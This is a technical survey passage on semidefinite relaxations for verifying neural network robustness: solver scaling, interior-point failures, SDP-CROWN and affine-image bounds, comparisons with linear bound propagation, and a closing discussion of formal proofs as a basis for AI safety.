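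The first two estimates are too pessimistic for neural networks, because the per-input SDP has only a few constraints per unit and its linear systems are therefore much smaller. By the $n^4$ rule, the 1,285-row programs of 2018 would have needed 22 terabytes of memory, yet each took only about 25 minutes on an ordinary processor. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that running time grows as about $n^3$ in practice. The last column applies that rate to the 25 minutes. At that rate, 50,000 units would still take years for each incorrect class.

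### Programs without an interior

An interior-point solver also needs the permitted set to have an interior, meaning that some matrix $P$ satisfies the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that often no such matrix exists for deep networks.

The test computes how large the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ can be. It was run on networks with 2 to 16 layers of 20 ReLUs, using images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. The solver worked with about 150 significant digits instead of the usual 16.

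| Layers | Highest possible smallest eigenvalue, MNIST (average) | Tests completed, MNIST | Tests completed, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00002 | 98% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.000000004 | 98% | 94% |
| 10 | 0, within numerical error | 18% | 26% |
| 12 | 0, within numerical error | 2% | 4% |
| 16 | 0, within numerical error | 0% | 0% |

This can happen when a unit is almost always off. If the unit's output lies between 0 and $u$, the range constraint limits the corresponding diagonal entry of $P$ to $u^2$. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than any diagonal entry, so if the unit's maximum output is 0.001, the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ is at most one millionth. Software can remove units that it has proved to be always off, but finding all of them is nearly as hard as the original problem.

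The smallest eigenvalue was again at or near zero on standard test networks with 2 to 9 layers of 100 units, whatever the training method, so small layers are not the cause.

When the feasible set has no interior, a solver may be unable to confirm that it has reached the optimum, and rounding errors can produce wrong answers. The dual bounds remain valid, but there may be no best choice of dual variables, because the bound can keep improving as some of them grow without limit.

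Ueda and colleagues designed five remedies, which solved 88% of the problems on which existing methods had failed. They also argue that the explicit ranges for hidden units bring no benefit and make the programs harder to solve. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiments, in which more than 90% of images went uncertified without those ranges, so dropping them may make a program solvable but leave its bound useless.

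### Solvers that avoid the large matrix

Dathathri and colleagues extended the dual approach of the gradient certificate to the per-input SDP. With fixed multipliers on the constraints, the objective becomes a quadratic function of all the units' values $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = k + g\cdot x + \tfrac12\, x^\top H x.$$

As before, the bound depends on an extreme eigenvalue of a matrix, here built from $g$ and $H$, and the Lanczos method needs only the products of this matrix with vectors. For any vector $w$, the two ingredients are

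$$g = \nabla\mathcal{L}(0), \qquad Hw = \nabla\bigl(w\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}\bigr)(0).$$

Since $\mathcal{L}$ consists of elementwise products and passes through single layers, automatic differentiation computes both with about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. The software never stores the matrix, so memory use grows only linearly with the number of units. For 10,000 units, Dathathri and colleagues estimate that an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

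Tests of the method used 500 images per network and limited how much each pixel could change. The convolutional networks below were not trained to be easy to verify.

| Network | Units | Withstand PGD | LP certificate | First-order SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | about 10,000 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, smaller network | about 10,000 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, larger network | about 20,000 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

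The first-order method also raised the share of images certified for the 2018 PGD-trained network with three hidden layers, from 82% with interior-point solutions to 91.0%. For comparison, 93.4% of images withstood PGD. The improvement came from narrower ranges for the hidden units, computed with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic, and not from the solver, whose bounds were slightly worse than the interior-point bounds on matching problems.

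Each convolutional problem took up to three hours on a graphics processor. The looseness of the bound is a more serious limit than running time. The gap between the certificate and PGD was 13 percentage points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 31 on the larger one, and it widened further in preliminary tests on bigger networks. Because its memory use is linear, the method can run on a very large network, but the resulting bound may be too loose to certify anything.

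Low-rank factorisation shrinks the matrix itself by writing it as $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has one row per unit and only a few columns. Every such product is positive semidefinite, so the solver no longer has to enforce that condition, but the problem is no longer convex. Hong-Ming Chiu and Richard Zhang developed this approach in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022). In a later test on an MNIST network with 994 units and an ℓ2 limit of 1, the method certified 53% of images when at most 54% were robust, taking about 20 minutes per image. The time still grows roughly as the cube of the number of units, and Chiu and colleagues could not run the method on any of their other networks, the smallest of which had 5,598 units.

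Batten and colleagues split the large matrix into one small matrix per pair of neighbouring layers. This layerwise decomposition works because the constraints connect only neighbouring layers. The small matrices must agree where they overlap. If they do, one can always fill in the missing entries to get a full positive semidefinite matrix, so the split does not loosen the bound. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) timed both versions on a nine-layer MNIST network with 200 units per layer. The single matrix took 13.6 hours per image, and the layerwise version took 15 minutes.

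Their own method removes the need for a separate program for each incorrect class. It adds a variable $\beta_i$ for each incorrect class $i$ and maximises

$$\sum_{i\ne y}\beta_i\,\bigl(f^i(\tilde x) - f^y(\tilde x)\bigr), \qquad \beta_i^2 = \beta_i, \qquad \sum_{i \ne y}\beta_i = 1.$$

The constraints force one $\beta_i$ to be 1 and the others to be 0, so the maximum is the worst-case margin over all classes. The objective and constraints are quadratic, so the usual semidefinite relaxation applies. The method also shrinks the program by replacing hidden units that are always on with linear expressions in earlier units.

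With ten classes, the results were mixed. On the network with 200 units per layer, the single program certified 71 of 100 images, compared with 56 for the layerwise method, but took 84 minutes per image instead of 15. On a similar network with 100 units per layer, it certified 25 of 96 images, compared with 41 for the layerwise method, and took ten times as long. The single program has an advantage when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, it took 35 minutes per image, while the layerwise method took 20 hours for the one image tried.

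On CIFAR-100, the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the method certified 121 of those. The limit on pixel changes was only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record.

### Semidefinite bounds inside linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation does not need a large matrix. It starts from the margin at the output and replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a straight line that bounds it. It then works backwards through the earlier layers until only a linear function of the input remains. CROWN is one such method, and α-CROWN improves it by tuning the slopes of the lines. These methods run on networks with millions of units.

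They are surprisingly loose when the limit applies to the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Consider the two-unit network of the earlier examples at $(0,0)$ with an ℓ2 limit of 1. The hidden units receive $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, each between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. The top of the usual triangle gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j) \le (z_j + \sqrt2)/2$, so

$$f(x) \;\le\; x_1 + \sqrt2 \;\le\; 2.414.$$

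The true maximum is 2. The lines have to hold for every pair of values in a square, but the real pairs lie in a disc, because $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2|x|^2 \le 2$. In the disc, $|z_1| + |z_2|$ is at most 2. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (z + |z|)/2$,

$$f(x) = x_1 + \tfrac12\bigl(|z_1| + |z_2|\bigr) \;\le\; x_1 + 1 \;\le\; 2,$$

which is exact. For $n$ units whose inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$ around zero, the constant term falls from $nr/2$ to $\sqrt n\, r/2$. This is an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

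SDP-CROWN adds this kind of bound to α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues derive the bound from the semidefinite relaxation of a single layer, for a ball with any centre. They solve the relaxation with a formula, which leaves only one extra number per layer to tune. Any positive value of that number gives a valid bound, so the method avoids both the large matrix and the solver that fails when the feasible set has no interior.

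With several layers, the method needs a ball containing the possible inputs to each layer. Each layer multiplies the radius by the spectral norm of its weight matrix, so the balls become too large to help unless training keeps those norms small. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to keep the norms small. Their largest CIFAR-10 network, with 65,546 units, classified 74% of images correctly.

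On that network, with an ℓ2 limit of 8/255, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of images and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%. At most 72.5% were robust. Much of this success came from the training, since multiplying the layers' spectral norms certified 47.5% in about a second. The limit is also very small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about a seventh of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

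On the MNIST network with 994 units, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images, compared with 53% for low-rank factorisation. SDP-CROWN is faster but loses much of the tightness of a full semidefinite program.

### Keeping the shape of each layer's inputs

A ball fits poorly if a layer stretches some directions much more than others. Suppose the two-unit network gives the second feature a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. The hidden units' inputs then fill an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, and a disc around it is ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

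Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the ellipse and require the bound to hold only for inputs of the form $Wx + b$, where $x$ lies in a ball or ellipsoid from the previous layer. This description of the inputs is exact for the first hidden layer. In later layers, errors come only from the set carried over from the previous layer. They also tune the slopes of the lines freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN.

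The exact version of this bound requires a number $\sigma$ at least as large as the top eigenvalue of a dense matrix $N$, which depends on the weights and the multipliers. To avoid computing the eigenvalue, the method uses the stricter condition

$$\sigma \;\ge\; N_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|N_{ij}| \quad\text{for every } i,$$

with positive numbers $l_i$ that it tunes along with everything else. This is Gershgorin's theorem again, applied after a rescaling that leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. In a convolutional layer, $N_{ij}$ is zero unless inputs $i$ and $j$ fall under the same filter position, so a graphics processor can evaluate the sums quickly.

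The next table gives the share of inputs certified under ℓ2 limits. β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branching, and the last column shows the affine-image method with branching added. The slope limits are estimates.

| Network and ℓ2 limit | Slope limit | Withstand PGD | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 1,132 | 98% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
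| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 514 | 98.5% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 325 | 75.5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 632 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for a small slope, 8/255 | 5 | 72.5% | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |

The first four networks matter most here because their training did not restrict the slope. A product of spectral norms certified no images on any of them, and the affine-image method did much better than SDP-CROWN. But these networks have only 5,598 or 9,326 units. The 65,546-unit network in the last row was retrained for SDP-CROWN, so its result does not show that the method works on ordinary networks of that size.

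### Size, time and certified share

| Method | Data | Units | Parameters | Limit | Time | Certified | Withstand PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point solver, one matrix (2018) | MNIST | 1,144 | 0.18 million | ℓ∞, 0.1 | up to 4 hours per image | 82% | 91% |
| First-order dual (2020) | MNIST | about 10,000 | 0.2 million | ℓ∞, 0.1 | up to 3 hours per problem | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| First-order dual (2020) | CIFAR-10 | about 20,000 | 2 million | ℓ∞, 2/255 | up to 3 hours per problem | 32.8% | 64.0% |
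| Low-rank factorisation | MNIST | 994 | 0.09 million | ℓ2, 1 | 20 minutes per image | 53% | 54% |
| Layerwise decomposition | MNIST | about 2,500 | about 0.5 million | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 15 minutes per image | 56% | – |
| One program for all classes (2026) | MNIST | about 2,500 | about 0.5 million | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 84 minutes per image | 71% | – |
| SDP-CROWN (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 65,546 | 2.5 million | ℓ2, 8/255 | 73 seconds per image | 63.5% | 72.5% |
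| Affine-image with branching (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 9,326 | 0.2 million | ℓ2, 32/255 | 49 seconds per image | 49% | 63.5% |
| Affine-image with branching (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 65,546 | 2.5 million | ℓ2, 8/255 | 14 seconds per image | 70.5% | 72.5% |

The hardware differs from row to row, so only large differences in time are meaningful. The fastest methods use semidefinite relaxations to derive formulas for single layers and use linear bound propagation for the rest. They no longer solve a semidefinite program over the whole network.

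### Comparison with linear bounds and branching

Chiu and colleagues note that many of the highest-ranked entries in the annual verification competition rely on linear bound propagation. Ueda and colleagues write that leading verifiers rarely use semidefinite relaxations. The semidefinite results under a per-pixel limit are all for networks smaller than the image networks on which α,β-CROWN settled most of the hard cases in the 2025 competition.

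The choice of norm explains much of the difference. When each input can vary independently within its own range, the lines that bound propagation uses are essentially the best possible for each unit. Branching then removes the remaining looseness in the bounds, as long as few units can switch. On the MNIST network with eight hidden layers, bound propagation with branching certified more images than the best semidefinite methods.

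The ranking usually reverses under an ℓ2 limit, as the second-to-last table shows. Branching starts from a much looser bound, and a larger perturbation lets more units switch, so the number of cases grows too fast. The semidefinite bounds start closer to the true value. Exceptions include the 994-unit MNIST network, where β-CROWN certified 39% of images and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%.

The two approaches also work well together. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the linear bound for each case in α,β-CROWN's branching procedure with their own bound. This raised the certified share on the 994-unit network from 44% to 49.5%, when at most 50.5% could be certified. So future progress may come from verifiers that use semidefinite bounds for some layers or norms and linear bounds for the rest.

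### Networks that remain out of reach

On this evidence, semidefinite methods cannot give useful guarantees for ordinary networks with more than about 20,000 units. Special training has raised this limit to about 65,000 units, but only for very small ℓ2 perturbations. By comparison, a standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. LipNeXt's certificates cover far larger networks, but they don't use semidefinite programming.

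None of these studies tests a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The affine-image method supports only ReLU networks so far. A transformer would need new relaxations, because its attention layers multiply activations together and exponentiate the results. The slope of ordinary attention is also unbounded over all inputs, so a global bound like the gradient certificate would be infinite. A language model's input is a sequence of words, for which "change every feature by at most $\epsilon$" has no obvious meaning.

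### Properties other than a fixed label

Semidefinite programs can verify any property that is a quadratic function of the network's activations, not just classification. Dathathri and colleagues used them to check a variational autoencoder, a generative model whose encoder turns an image into a short code with some uncertainty and whose decoder turns codes back into images. They asked whether small changes to the code could make the decoder produce a very different image.

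Let $s$ be the original image and $\hat s$ the decoder's output. The property is

$$|s - \hat s|^2 \;=\; |s|^2 - 2\,s\cdot\hat s + |\hat s|^2 \;\le\; 40.97$$

for every code whose entries each stay within a chosen number of standard deviations of the encoder's average. The threshold is the median squared distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. The term $|\hat s|^2$ is a sum of diagonal entries of $P$, so the semidefinite relaxation handles it directly. A linear program would first have to replace it with something linear, which loosens the bound.

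The decoder had about 10,000 units. The semidefinite method verified half of the test images when the code could change by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for interval arithmetic. Up to 0.1 standard deviations, the semidefinite results were close to the limit set by PGD. Dathathri and colleagues mention conservation of energy in a learned model of a physical system as another quadratic property, but do not test it.

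Generative models could also help describe realistic changes to a photograph. Researchers have modelled changes in lighting or skin tone as small movements in the code of a generative model. A verifier can then treat the decoder and the classifier as one long network and certify a ball of codes. However, the proof covers only images the decoder can produce. If the decoder renders evening light badly, a certificate for "changes in lighting" does not cover real photographs taken in the evening.

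Visible patches are easier to describe, at least in part. If the attacker controls a 5-by-5 square at a known position, those 25 pixels can take any value and the others stay fixed, which is again a box. But an MNIST image has 576 positions for the square and nine incorrect classes, so it needs 5,184 programs. At the 2018 speed of 25 minutes per program, these would take 90 days. There is also no agreed list of patch sizes, shapes and colours, and a real patch may appear at an angle or in shadow.

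Rewordings and shifts in the data are even harder to certify against. No formula separates all the rewordings that preserve a sentence's meaning from those that change it. Data can shift when, for example, a hospital moves to a new scanner. Certificates for the old images prove nothing about images from the new scanner, which need their own checks.

### Proofs as a basis for AI safety

One reason to base safety guarantees on such proofs is that a correct certificate, unlike testing, covers every attack in the stated set, including those nobody has thought of. Some safety requirements are also precise enough to prove, such as a requirement that a robot never enter certain states. Dathathri and colleagues point out that many safety-critical systems, such as learned controllers in embedded devices, use small networks, and networks of that size may already be small enough to certify. A proof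 might also help with a system too large to verify, if a small verified controller could block its dangerous actions.

The main objection to relying on proofs is that many of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as deception or help with a crime, have no agreed definition in terms of a network's inputs and activations, so there is no precise statement to prove. A certificate for tiny pixel changes could then give people unjustified confidence. A verified controller does not fully solve this, because someone still has to specify which actions are dangerous, and proving that the controller blocks their effects requires an accurate model of its surroundings. Guarantees can also make a system worse at its task, as the loss of accuracy in certified image classifiers shows. For now, the case for proofs is much stronger for small controllers with known unsafe states than for general-purpose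 language models, which lack both a suitable specification and a semidefinite method that works at their size.
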